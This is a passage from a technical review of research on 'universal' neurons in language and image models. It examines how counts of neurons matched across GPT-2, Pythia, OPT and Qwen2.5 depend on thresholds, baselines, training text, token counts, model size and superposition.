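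It is unclear how the 105 neurons that respond to the opening marker qualify as universal. The researchers left the marker out of their correlations, so activity at that position cannot raise a neuron's score. Any of these neurons that passed the threshold must have correlated across seeds on the rest of the text, where their activity may be quite different from their response to the marker.

### Persistence during training

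The experiment used fully trained models. Nandan and colleagues later followed universal neurons through training by comparing five GPT-2 small models at five checkpoints (saved stages of training). They identified universal neurons at each checkpoint from pairwise correlations and found that these neurons were highly stable across checkpoints, particularly in the early and deeper layers.

Some stability is expected, because each checkpoint's weights develop from those of the previous one. A neuron usually stays much the same from one checkpoint to the next, so most neurons may keep their function whether or not they are universal. To test whether universal neurons are unusually stable, researchers could correlate each neuron's activations with its own activations at an earlier checkpoint, then compare the results for universal and non-universal neurons.

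Even if most neurons stay in the set from one checkpoint to the next, the set can change considerably over a whole run. If it lost 10 percent of its neurons in each of the four intervals between checkpoints and none returned, only 66 percent of the original set would remain at the end. Some of the lost neurons would probably be ones whose excess correlation fell from just above the threshold to just below it, with little change in what they do.

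### Ablation

Nandan and colleagues also ran ablations, setting chosen neurons to zero and measuring the change in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. They concluded that universal neurons have a significant effect on predictions. Bau and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neurons with counterparts in translation models.

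The conclusions an ablation result can support depend partly on the procedure. If researchers zero neurons in only one layer, later layers can often compensate for part of the damage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that ablating neurons one by one can also mislead when several similar neurons perform the same function or when neurons cancel each other out.

A fair test also needs a control that removes an equal number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with similar weights and a similar frequency of activation. Universal neurons have larger weights, and the most common family lies in the first two layers, where damage affects everything that follows. Removing them could therefore be harmful because of their weights or position. Without the control, an ablation can support the claim that universal neurons affect predictions, but not that they matter because they are universal.

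Setting activations to zero could also make the comparison uneven. Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens, so zeroing them removes mainly their rare, strong activity. Other neurons usually have roughly normal pre-activations, so zeroing them also removes a steady average contribution. For example, a neuron with a standard normal pre-activation has an average activation of 0.28 after the GeLU. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would avoid this difference.

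## How the count depends on threshold, text and definition

Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons in GPT-2 small at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and found almost five times as many at 0.4 as at 0.6. Their share at 0.5 differs from the one Gurnee and colleagues had found for the same five models, so the count also depends on choices other than the threshold.

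### Moving the threshold

Nandan and colleagues measured the share of universal neurons at three checkpoints and averaged it across models. The last column gives the final percentages as neuron counts, out of 36,864.

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | Neurons at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | about 4,177 |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | about 2,105 |
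| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | about 888 |

These percentages come from the first version of their 2025 paper, which scores each pair of models separately. The later version uses five checkpoints and defines the criterion differently, so its percentages may not be comparable with these.

The table shows no sign of a gap between the scores of universal neurons and those of other neurons. If there were a gap, moving the threshold within it would leave the count unchanged. But about 58 percent of the neurons that pass at 0.5 fail at 0.6, and nearly as many neurons score between 0.4 and 0.5 as above 0.5. A curve through the three shares implies that moving the threshold by 0.01 near 0.5 adds or removes about 160 neurons. "Universal" is therefore better understood as a label for the top of a continuous range than as a type of neuron.

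Neurons with the same excess correlation can also differ in how closely their partners match them. A neuron with a baseline of 0.1 passes the 0.5 threshold when its raw correlation exceeds 0.6, which means its partner accounts for more than 36 percent of its variance. A neuron with a baseline of 0.3 needs a raw correlation above 0.8, so its partner must account for more than 64 percent.

Comparisons within a study depend much less on the threshold than the number of universal neurons does. Between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, the share of universal neurons grew by 18 percent at the lowest threshold and by about 20 percent at the other two.

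The choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the unusually high share in GPT-2 small either. Gurnee and colleagues compared the full distributions of raw, baseline and excess correlations in their three reference models. The distributions for GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M were almost identical, and GPT-2 small was the outlier.

When many neurons score close to the threshold, membership of the universal set is also less stable, because small changes in score can move neurons across it. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. The average count rose from about 1,747 neurons at 100,000 steps to 2,050 at 200,000. If exactly 80 percent had stayed, about 350 neurons would have left the set and 650 would have joined it, a net gain of about 300. Persistence was above 90 percent in layers 10 and 11 and lower in layers 3 to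 5.

### Two figures for GPT-2 small

At the same threshold of 0.5, the two studies report 4.16 and 5.71 percent for GPT-2 small. The higher figure lies outside the often-quoted range of 1 to 5 percent. It amounts to about 570 more neurons, an increase of 37 percent. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Gurnee and colleagues | Nandan and colleagues, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.5 | 4.16% | 5.71% |
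| Training steps | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Tokens | 100 million | 5 million |
| Text | Test set of the Pile | The Pile without its copyrighted parts |
| Scoring | Average excess over four models | Each of four pairs separately |

The difference in training probably doesn't explain the higher figure. The share rose by 0.82 percentage points between 100,000 and 200,000 steps and by another 0.15 by 300,000. If it kept rising slowly, Nandan and colleagues would have found slightly more than 5.71 percent in the fully trained models, which would widen the gap between the studies. The gap would narrow only if the share fell unexpectedly late in training.

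Scoring each pair separately tends to raise the share. A neuron with an average excess of 0.48 may reach 0.52 with one of the four models and count as universal in that pair, while a neuron with an average of 0.52 may drop to 0.48 in one pair and not count there. The gains outnumber the losses because more neurons have averages near 0.48 than near 0.52.

This effect is probably small. In GPT-2 medium, the highest and lowest of a universal neuron's four maximum correlations differ by 0.105 on average. If the four values are roughly normally distributed, each is typically about 0.04 from the neuron's average. Based on the shares in the threshold table, variation of this size would add about 0.2 percentage points, while the studies differ by 1.55 points. Scoring could explain the whole difference only if the four values varied more than twice as much in GPT-2 small as in GPT-2 medium.

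Using fewer tokens makes each correlation noisier, and noise raises the count because more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it. For neurons that are active on many tokens, 5 million tokens are enough to make the noise negligible, so any increase would have to come from rarely active neurons.

The remaining differences are in the text. Gurnee and colleagues left out the marker that opens each passage, and Nandan and colleagues do not report whether they did. If Nandan and colleagues kept it, some neurons could have passed because they respond strongly at that position. The random mixtures would also respond there, which would offset part of the gain.

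The published figures therefore allow researchers to estimate the effects of training and scoring, but not to separate the effect of the number of tokens from those of the choice of text and the treatment of the marker. Researchers could isolate each effect with little extra work. They could measure the effect of scoring without rerunning any model by averaging the four excess values that Nandan and colleagues computed for each neuron. They could measure the effect of the token count by repeating the 100-million-token experiment on a random 5 percent of its passages.

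A systematic difference in excess correlation as small as 0.04 could account for the entire disagreement. On the curve through the three shares, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.54 would lower the share from 5.71 percent to 4.16 percent.

### Averaging across comparison models

Suppose a neuron's best correlations in four comparison models are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and its baseline is 0.2 in each. Its average correlation is 0.725 and its excess is 0.525, so it counts as universal under the rule of Gurnee and colleagues, even though its best match in the fourth model is no better than a random mixture of neurons. If each pair of models were scored separately, the neuron would count in three of the four pairs, and it would not count at all under a rule that required a match in every model.

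Averaging can also reject a neuron that has some resemblance to a neuron in every model. With the same baseline, correlations of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 give an average excess of 0.4875, so the neuron fails. It fails even though it passes in three pairs, like the previous neuron, and has a better match in the fourth.

With four comparison models and a threshold of 0.5, a neuron can count as universal even if it lacks a counterpart in one of them. If its excess is zero in that model, it must average more than 0.67 in the other three. A neuron whose excess is zero in two models cannot qualify, because its excess would have to average more than 1 in the remaining two, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

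Universal neurons that lack a counterpart in some model must be uncommon in GPT-2 medium. If a neuron's baselines are similar across models, a missing counterpart implies a gap of at least about 0.67 between its highest and lowest correlations. The mean gap is 0.105, so at most 16 percent of the universal neurons can have a gap that large. Removing them all would only reduce the universal share from 1.27 to 1.07 percent.

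In the first version of their paper, Nandan and colleagues score four comparisons separately and obtain four sets of universal neurons, which contain about 2,105 neurons on average at 300,000 steps. This average does not show how much the sets overlap. The number of neurons that are universal in at least one comparison could be anywhere from about 2,105, if the sets are identical, to about 8,420, if they do not overlap. The small gaps in GPT-2 medium suggest that the sets overlap heavily.

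Dravid and colleagues use a stricter rule when they compare three model families. They match the neurons of one model with those of each of the other two and keep only the neurons that have a partner in both. Under this rule, the share of neurons kept can only fall or stay the same as researchers add models. If a procedure finds a neuron's true counterpart 95 percent of the time, independently in each model, the neuron has an 81 percent chance of passing with four comparison models but only 60 percent with ten. Counts that require a match in every model are therefore comparable only if the number of models is the same.

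### Training text and test text

The correlation between two neurons can depend on the text used to measure it. Stanford CRFM trained the GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, but Gurnee and colleagues measured the correlations on the Pile, which is more varied. Dravid and colleagues sorted the Pile's validation text into five categories. General prose made up 34 percent of the tokens, formal and scientific text 46 percent, and code 12 percent. The test set used to score the GPT-2 models probably has a similar mix. If so, much of it was unlike most of their training text. Pythia-160M had no such mismatch because it was trained on the Pile.

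Measuring correlation on text unlike the models' training data could hide a match between neurons. Suppose neuron A in one model and neuron B in another both fire on years, with equal strength, and years make up 0.2 percent of tokens. A also fires on a punctuation mark that is common in code, which accounts for another 0.6 percent of tokens. On text without code, their correlation is 1. On text that includes code, A fires four times as often as B, and the correlation falls to about 0.5. If A's model saw little code in training, A's response to the punctuation mark may result only from the model's random seed and have no bearing on how A processes ordinary web text.

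Mixed text can also make unrelated neurons look similar. Suppose two neurons fire only in code, each independently on a random half of the code tokens. Their correlation within code is zero, but if code makes up 12 percent of the text, their overall correlation is 0.47, because neither fires on the other 88 percent. The random-rotation baseline will remove part of this similarity if many neurons in the layer respond to code.

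These two effects work in opposite directions, so GPT-2's share could rise or fall on OpenWebText. The mismatch cannot be the main reason the reported shares differ, since GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than Pythia-160M despite the less familiar text.

The count also depends on which tokens are included. Leaving out line breaks, as Gurnee and colleagues did, keeps them from dominating the correlations, but it also removes the evidence for any neuron that mainly detects line breaks. Such a neuron could have an exact counterpart in every seed and still not be counted as universal, because the correlation would compare only its faint background activity on the remaining tokens.

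Passage length has a similar effect on position neurons. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at a time and Pythia-160M 2,048, but the researchers cut the text into passages of 512, so a neuron that fires only around position 800 would never have fired. This probably affects few neurons, since the position neurons they found were concentrated in the first three layers, but longer passages could reveal universal neurons that theirs could not.

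### Neurons that seldom fire

A neuron that fires once per million tokens fires about 100 times in 100 million tokens but only about 5 times in 5 million. Suppose it always fires with the same strength and is silent on all other tokens. If a neuron in another model fires equally often, the correlation between them is almost exactly the fraction of firings they share. The random baseline for such a rare neuron is close to zero, so the pair must share more than half of their firings to pass the 0.5 threshold.

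With only 5 firings, the observed fraction can be far from the true one. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a pair passes:

| True fraction of shared firings | Chance of passing with 100 firings | Chance of passing with 5 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 2% | 32% |
| 0.7 | almost 100% | 84% |

On the smaller sample, a pair that should fail the threshold passes almost a third of the time, and a pair that should pass fails about a sixth of the time. If more rare neurons have true correlations just below the threshold than just above it, the smaller sample will produce a higher count.

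Real text makes small samples less reliable than this calculation suggests. All 5 firings might come from one document that repeats an unusual string. A neuron in the other model that responds to something else in the same string would have a correlation near 1 with the first neuron, and more documents would be needed to tell them apart. Firings also vary in strength. If a neuron's 5 activations are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a neuron that fires only on the token with activation 10 has a correlation of 0.98 with it.

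The GeLU can also keep the correlation between rarely firing neurons low, however much text is used. A GPT-2 neuron's output is rarely exactly zero, because clearly negative inputs still produce small negative activations. Suppose this background activity has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the neuron reaches an activation of 5 once per million tokens. The background contributes 0.0004 to the variance and the firings only 0.000025, or about 6 percent of the total. If a neuron in another model fires on exactly the same tokens but has unrelated background activity, the correlation between the two is only about 0.06. Both neurons would have to fire 16 times as often for it to reach 0.5.

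The method can miss neurons that precisely detect rare features. A small sample makes the correlation unreliable when these neurons have low background activity, and higher background activity hides a match regardless of sample size. In such cases, it would be more informative to compute the correlation only on tokens where at least one of the two neurons is strongly active, but the result would not be comparable with the usual score.

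Some neurons do not fire at all on the chosen text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found that many neurons in the early layers of the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. OPT uses the ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron that never fires has no variance and its correlation is undefined. Researchers then have to decide whether to include such neurons in the total. If 10 percent of a model's neurons never fired and 5.71 percent of all its neurons were universal, the share among those that fired would be 6.3 percent.

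### Tests with different amounts and kinds of data

Dravid and colleagues tested how their matches depend on the number of tokens. They compared a Pythia model and an OPT model, each with nearly 7 billion parameters, using random sequences from the Pile's validation text. They repeated the matching on increasing amounts of text, from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, each time counting the matches and measuring their overlap with the previous set. The set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the amount of text grew. They used about 10 million tokens for their main experiments as a compromise between stability and computation.

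This supports using millions of tokens instead of thousands, but it does not show that the GPT-2 counts have converged at 5 million. Dravid and colleagues matched mutual nearest neighbours without a correlation threshold, so noise changes their set of matches only if it changes a neuron's best partner. In the GPT-2 studies, noise can also move a neuron's correlation across the 0.5 threshold while its best partner stays the same.

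One experiment on vision models compared a diffusion model, which generates images, with OpenCLIP, which was trained to relate images to captions. As the number of images increased from 1 to 50,000, the number of matches levelled off and the overlap between successive sets approached 1.

They could record the diffusion model's activations only on images it generated itself, so they also tested whether using generated images changes the count. They matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2, another image-analysing model, once on real images and once on generated ones. With at least 25,000 images, the generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches as the real ones. The overlap, which is the number of matches in both sets divided by the number in either, was roughly 0.8.

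The two sets differ more than their sizes suggest. For every 100 matches on real images, there were about 93 on generated images, and an overlap of 0.8 implies that about 86 were common to both. Roughly 14 matches therefore disappeared and 7 new ones appeared, but a study that reported only the totals would show just a 7 percent drop.

Dravid and colleagues conclude that the change in images had a modest effect. This is reasonable for that comparison, but generated images imitate real ones, so switching between them is a much smaller change than switching from web text to code or scientific papers. A more direct test for GPT-2 would score the same five models on both OpenWebText and the Pile, with equal numbers of tokens, and compare the two sets of universal neurons.

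### Percentages from image networks

Li and colleagues found that 83 percent of the channels in the first layer of an image network had a partner with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 8 percent in the fourth layer. The overall share across the five convolutional layers, weighted by the number of channels in each, is about 35 percent. The 1 to 5 percent reported for GPT-2 measures something different, so comparing the two figures does not show that image networks share far more of their neurons.

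The most important difference is that Li and colleagues applied their threshold to the raw correlation, whereas the GPT-2 studies applied theirs to the excess over a baseline. If every neuron in GPT-2 small had a baseline of 0.2, a raw threshold of 0.5 would correspond to an excess of only 0.3. More than 11.33 percent of neurons would then pass, since that many pass at an excess of 0.4 in the experiment by Nandan and colleagues. The image percentages would have been lower, possibly by a lot, if Li and colleagues had subtracted a baseline. In the rotation test by Kapoor and colleagues, an image network's matching scores still reached 0.58 with random axes.

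Restricting matches to the same layer has the opposite effect. In Li and colleagues' study, a first-layer channel had only 96 possible partners. In the earlier example of unrelated units, the best match among GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons had a correlation of about 0.22, and the best of 96 would reach only about 0.12. Li and colleagues could also have missed counterparts in neighbouring layers. Searching the whole network would therefore find at least as many partners above 0.5 under the best-match rule.

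The inputs also differ. Li and colleagues used validation photographs from the same collection as the training images, so the inputs resembled the training data. Each photograph gave one activation per channel at each position, and neighbouring positions often contain nearly the same pattern, so the number of activations overstates the amount of independent evidence.

No single correction can convert one set of percentages into the other, because some of these differences raise the image figures and others lower them. A fair comparison would apply the same random-rotation baseline, pairing rule and range of layers to both kinds of network. Even then, a channel that applies one detector across an image is a different kind of unit from an MLP neuron that processes one token at a time.

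### What a comparable count requires

To let others compare its count, a study has to specify the models and checkpoints, which model served as the reference, and which layers it searched for partners. It also needs to state the pairing rule, whether it used signed or absolute correlation, and how it built the baseline, including whether it standardised the neurons before mixing them. For the text, it needs to report the source, the number of tokens, the passage length, which tokens it excluded, and how many neurons fired too rarely on it for a reliable correlation.

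Researchers could publish each neuron's maximum correlation and baseline for every comparison model instead of a single percentage. For GPT-2 small and four comparison models, that is 294,912 numbers, which take up little more than a megabyte. Other researchers could then apply any threshold, average the correlations across models or require a match in all of them, without rerunning the models. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and data, which makes such reanalysis easier.

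Such a file would still describe only one text. Repeating the measurement on a second text, preferably one similar to the models' training data, would show how much the result depends on the text. The study should then report how many neurons are universal on both texts, because the percentage of universal neurons can be the same on each text even if the neurons are largely different.

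## Whether the matched share shrinks in larger models

Model size alone cannot explain the differences in universal share in the 2024 results. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.27 percent in GPT-2 medium, which suggests that it falls as models grow. But Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, had a share of only 1.26 percent.

The two GPT-2 models differ in depth and width but have the same training data, dropout rate, position encoding and numerical precision. Pythia-160M differs from GPT-2 small in all four, and any of these differences could have lowered its matched share.

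Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, citing a 2023 finding by Bills and colleagues that fewer neurons in larger models have good plain-language explanations. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds. Nandan and colleagues later studied only GPT-2 small, so their results do not settle it either.

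Duplicate neurons may account for part of the gap. GPT-2 small has more neurons whose weights closely resemble those of another neuron in the same model, and the best-match rule can count them all. Counting only mutual nearest neighbours in the same models would test this.

### Matches between model families

In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues studied the effect of size in much larger models, using four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. At each size they paired models from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B. They ran both models in each pair on about 10 million tokens from the Pile and counted the neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours.

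Models from different families often tokenize text differently, so the researchers compared activations over stretches of text that begin and end at token boundaries common to both models. For example, if one model splits "neurons fire" into "neuro", "ns" and " fire", and another into "ne", "urons" and " fire", their only shared internal boundary is before " fire", so the comparison uses the stretches "neurons" and " fire". A neuron's value on each stretch is its average activation over the tokens there. Averaging can obscure a neuron's response to a fragment such as "ns", which may hide some matches.

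The number of matches $R$ grew with the number of neurons $N$, averaged over the paired models, roughly as a power law:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families. The matched share is $R/N = cN^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as $N$ grows when $\alpha$ is below 1. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has $10^{0.6}$, or about four, times as many matches, so its matched share is about 40 percent of the smaller model's. The language models in the study ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50.

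| Exponent | Matches, 10 times the neurons | Share remaining | Matches, 50 times the neurons | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 50% | 15.5 times | 31% |

The power laws fit closely, with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and three steadily rising points often lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The results are good evidence that the number of matches grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but weaker evidence that the growth follows an exact power law or continues beyond 30 billion parameters. The controls with shuffled inputs and untrained networks, described earlier, make it unlikely that the matching procedure alone produces the trend.

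The researchers found exponents in the same range for image models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, but matches in the DINOv3 family did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how neurons represent features. If so, the trend depends on the training method as well as model size.

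The power law is too gradual to account for the drop in share from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 medium has 2.67 times as many neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, it would have 1.8 times as many matches, and its share would be about two thirds of GPT-2 small's, or 2.8 percent. Its actual share was 1.27 percent, and the number of universal neurons fell from about 1,530 to 1,253 instead of rising. The two studies count matches differently, so the exponent may not apply exactly to GPT-2, but something besides the general trend probably contributed to the drop.

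### A model of limited neuron capacity

To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for clean representation in single neurons. The model ranks features by importance, or how much each helps reduce the network's loss. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. If $\beta$ is 2, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

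Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. A feature that accounts for 75 percent of its neuron's variance has a score of 3. If the remaining variance is unrelated in two networks, neurons with the same score $s$ for the same feature correlate at $s/(1+s)$, which is 0.75 for a score of 3. In the model, a feature is matched if its score is at least a threshold $\tau$ greater than 1, so the correlation must be above 0.5.

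The network has a limited budget for isolation, which it distributes to maximise the total benefit:

$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

The budget is proportional to $N$ on the assumption that the total variance of the activations grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. The logarithm represents diminishing returns. Estimating the feature from its neuron leaves a fraction $1/(1+s_r)$ of the feature's variance unexplained. This fraction is a half at a score of 1, a quarter at 3 and an eighth at 7, so each halving requires twice as large an increase in isolation as the one before.

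At the best allocation, a little extra isolation brings the same benefit for every feature that receives any. This condition gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for all less important features. The cutoff $r_0$ depends on the budget. The scores add up to a total roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features that reach the threshold is $r_0/(1+\tau)^{1/\beta}$, which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, matches grow more slowly than neurons.

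In an invented example, $\beta$ is 2, $\tau$ is 3 and each neuron adds one unit to the budget. If $r_0$ is 100, the top 50 features reach the threshold, and the scores add up to about 16,250, which is also the number of neurons needed. For 100 features to reach the threshold, $r_0$ has to be 200, which requires about 65,400 neurons. The number of matches doubles while the number of neurons roughly quadruples, so the matched share falls from 0.31 to 0.15 percent. Most of the extra budget goes to features that already had clean neurons. The score of the most important feature rises from 9,999 to 39,999, and that feature uses about 60 percent of the budget in both networks.

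The share keeps falling only if isolation can increase without limit. With any fixed upper limit, the total would eventually grow only in proportion to $r_0$, so matches would grow in proportion to $N$ and the share would stop falling. Real neurons may well have such a limit, since a network probably gains little from making an already clean neuron thousands of times cleaner.

The model also assumes that networks always have more features than neurons, that separately trained networks rank features similarly, and that each network mixes the less important features differently. It therefore assumes superposition and does not test whether superposition causes missing matches.

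The measured exponents don't test the model either. They correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, but any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ greater than 1, and the researchers did not measure $\beta$ in real networks. They also ran simulations in which the number of matches grew with an exponent within about 0.05 of $1/\beta$, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that mutual nearest-neighbour matching can recover the predicted pattern, but not that training produces it.

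A looser matching rule should increase the number of matches without changing the exponent, because $\tau$ affects only the constant in front of $N^{1/\beta}$. Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia and OPT by requiring only that each neuron be among the other's top $k$ partners. Larger values of $k$ gave more matches, and the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1.

### Selectivity and specialisation

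The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become less so. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector the language model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. For each neuron, they then computed the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of these similarities. It is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the others, and near zero if its effects follow a normal distribution.

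In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for unmatched neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same general pattern.

Selection could explain part of the rise. If selective neurons are more likely to match, a matched set that shrinks from 10 to 4 percent of neurons will be more selective on average, even if neurons overall have not changed. But this would also leave more fairly selective neurons in the unmatched group and raise its average selectivity. That average fell instead. A change in depth is also unlikely to explain the rise. Neurons with high kurtosis are more common in later layers of GPT-2 medium, but the researchers found no consistent change in the depth of matches as models grew.

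The kurtosis measures a neuron's effect on the model's output, not what activates it. To test what activates neurons in image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained the neuron's activity. The share of yes answers rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79 percent accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so its judgments are informative but noisy.

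Matched neurons also became more specialised. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of the text that most activated the matched neurons, relative to how common they are in the Pile, while general prose and conversation made up less. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger models had not seen more code. This fits the prediction that larger networks can isolate rarer features.

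In a case study, the researchers used one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. They selected the functions with the highest average activation until the selection was as large as the amount of JavaScript in the collection. About 98 percent of the selection was JavaScript, compared with 9 percent for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 6 percent for a random selection. The matched neuron detects JavaScript precisely, but comparing two neurons cannot show how common such detectors are.

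### Different families and weak matches

The decline in the matched share might not occur between models that differ only in seed, because Dravid and colleagues always compared models from different families, which also differ in training data and design. If larger models learn more features that depend on their training data, the share of matches between families could fall while the share between seeds stayed constant.

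Results on attention heads suggest that comparing models of different sizes and comparing seeds of the same size can give different trends. Trott tracked how heads that attend to the previous token develop during training in Pythia models. The timing was more similar between models of different sizes when both were larger, but it varied more among seeds of the same size as size increased. These results cover only the timing of one kind of head, so they do not show whether the matched share of neurons between seeds would rise or fall in larger models.

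Dravid and colleagues also set no correlation threshold, whereas the capacity model counts only pairs above 0.5. The trend they measured could therefore differ from the trend among close matches.

The matched share could also fall because larger models have more duplicate neurons, which the mutual rule can drop even when they have counterparts. The test with looser rules makes this less likely to explain the whole trend, at least for small groups of duplicates. Applying the best-match rule with a fixed threshold to the same models would test this explanation more directly.

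### Comparisons between seeds

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of width in image networks, using pairs of networks that differed only in initial weights and training data order. They matched neurons one to one in ResNet20, a small image classifier, and in versions up to 32 times as wide. The average correlation of the matched neurons stayed almost constant across widths.

This is some evidence against a falling share, but the average correlation could stay the same while the share fell if the correlations of the remaining neurons rose enough to compensate. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with 32 times as many neurons would have a quarter of the matched share. Brown and colleagues also changed only the width, whereas larger language models are usually deeper as well.

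Other kinds of similarity can increase with size, so a falling share of matched neurons would not mean that larger models are less alike overall. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared image networks using a method that looks for correlated combinations of neurons instead of single ones. By this measure, wider networks trained from different seeds were much more similar to each other than narrower ones were. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models' next-token probabilities differ between seeds. After an early period of divergence, the predictions of larger models became more alike again as training continued, while those of smaller models never did.

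The most direct test would match MLP neurons between language models of the same size that differ only in seed, and repeat this at several sizes. Existing studies of this kind appear to cover only the small and medium GPT-2 models. The PolyPythias collection contains suitable models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues used them to study performance, representations and changes in the weights during training, but did not match individual neurons.

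The largest PolyPythias models have 32 times as many neurons as the smallest, so an exponent of 0.6 would again reduce the matched share to a quarter of its value in the smallest models. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of models at each size, enough to estimate how much the share varies between pairs. Researchers could also count matches under both the best-match and mutual rules to help separate the effect of size from the effect of duplicate neurons.

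Computing the correlations would be feasible. Dravid and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight GPUs to match two models with around 100 million parameters, and about 24 hours for two with around 30 billion. Extending the test far beyond 410 million parameters would take much more compute, because researchers would first have to train several copies of each larger model.

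## Why most neurons have no close match

In each of the three models that Gurnee and colleagues scored, more than 95 percent of the neurons fell short of the universality threshold. The strict threshold explains some of this, but even with a threshold of 0.4, almost 89 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small failed. Four other explanations are plausible. The comparison model may have a neuron that responds to only some of the same things, or a small group of neurons that hold the same information along different axes. It may represent the same features but spread them over its neurons differently, or it may never have learned those features. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and even to the same neuron.

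### Partial overlap

Suppose a neuron in each model responds to the same signal $s$, but each neuron also responds to other things. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, their activations are

$$x = \sqrt{f}\,s + \sqrt{1-f}\,u, \qquad y = \sqrt{g}\,s + \sqrt{1-g}\,v.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the fractions of each neuron's variance that come from the shared signal. The remainders $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to $s$ and to each other, so only the shared terms contribute to the correlation:

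$$\rho = \sqrt{fg}.$$

If the random-rotation baseline is 0.2, a neuron needs a raw correlation above 0.7 to have an excess above 0.5. When the shared signal has equal weight in both neurons, $\rho$ equals $f$, so the signal has to account for at least 70 percent of the variance in each. If one neuron is less selective, the other has to be more so:

| Shared part of the first neuron | Shared part the second neuron needs |
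|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 49% |

A neuron that gets less than 49 percent of its variance from the shared signal has no match, even if the other model has a neuron that responds only to that signal. Two neurons that each get 60 percent of their variance from years, and the rest from unrelated things, correlate at 0.6. Their excess correlation is 0.4, so the method records no match, although a person looking at their strongest activations might call both year neurons.

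*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) considers neurons that mix unrelated features in equal parts. A neuron that mixes $n$ features has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a clean detector for one of them, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. In another of the paper's examples, one network pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Each neuron shares one of its two features with its best match, so their correlation is 0.5. Both networks represent every feature, but with a baseline of 0.2 every neuron would have an excess of only 0.3.

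They also tested whether training produces such different arrangements. They trained pairs of very small networks, differing only in their seed, to compress 64 features, each active 10 percent of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. In networks this simple, the weights show which features each neuron represents, so the researchers compared neurons by their weights on the features that both networks had kept. Almost all the neurons had a best correlation below 0.5. There were too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so the experiment shows that different seeds can lead to different mixtures when features have to share neurons. It doesn't show how often features share neurons in GPT-2.

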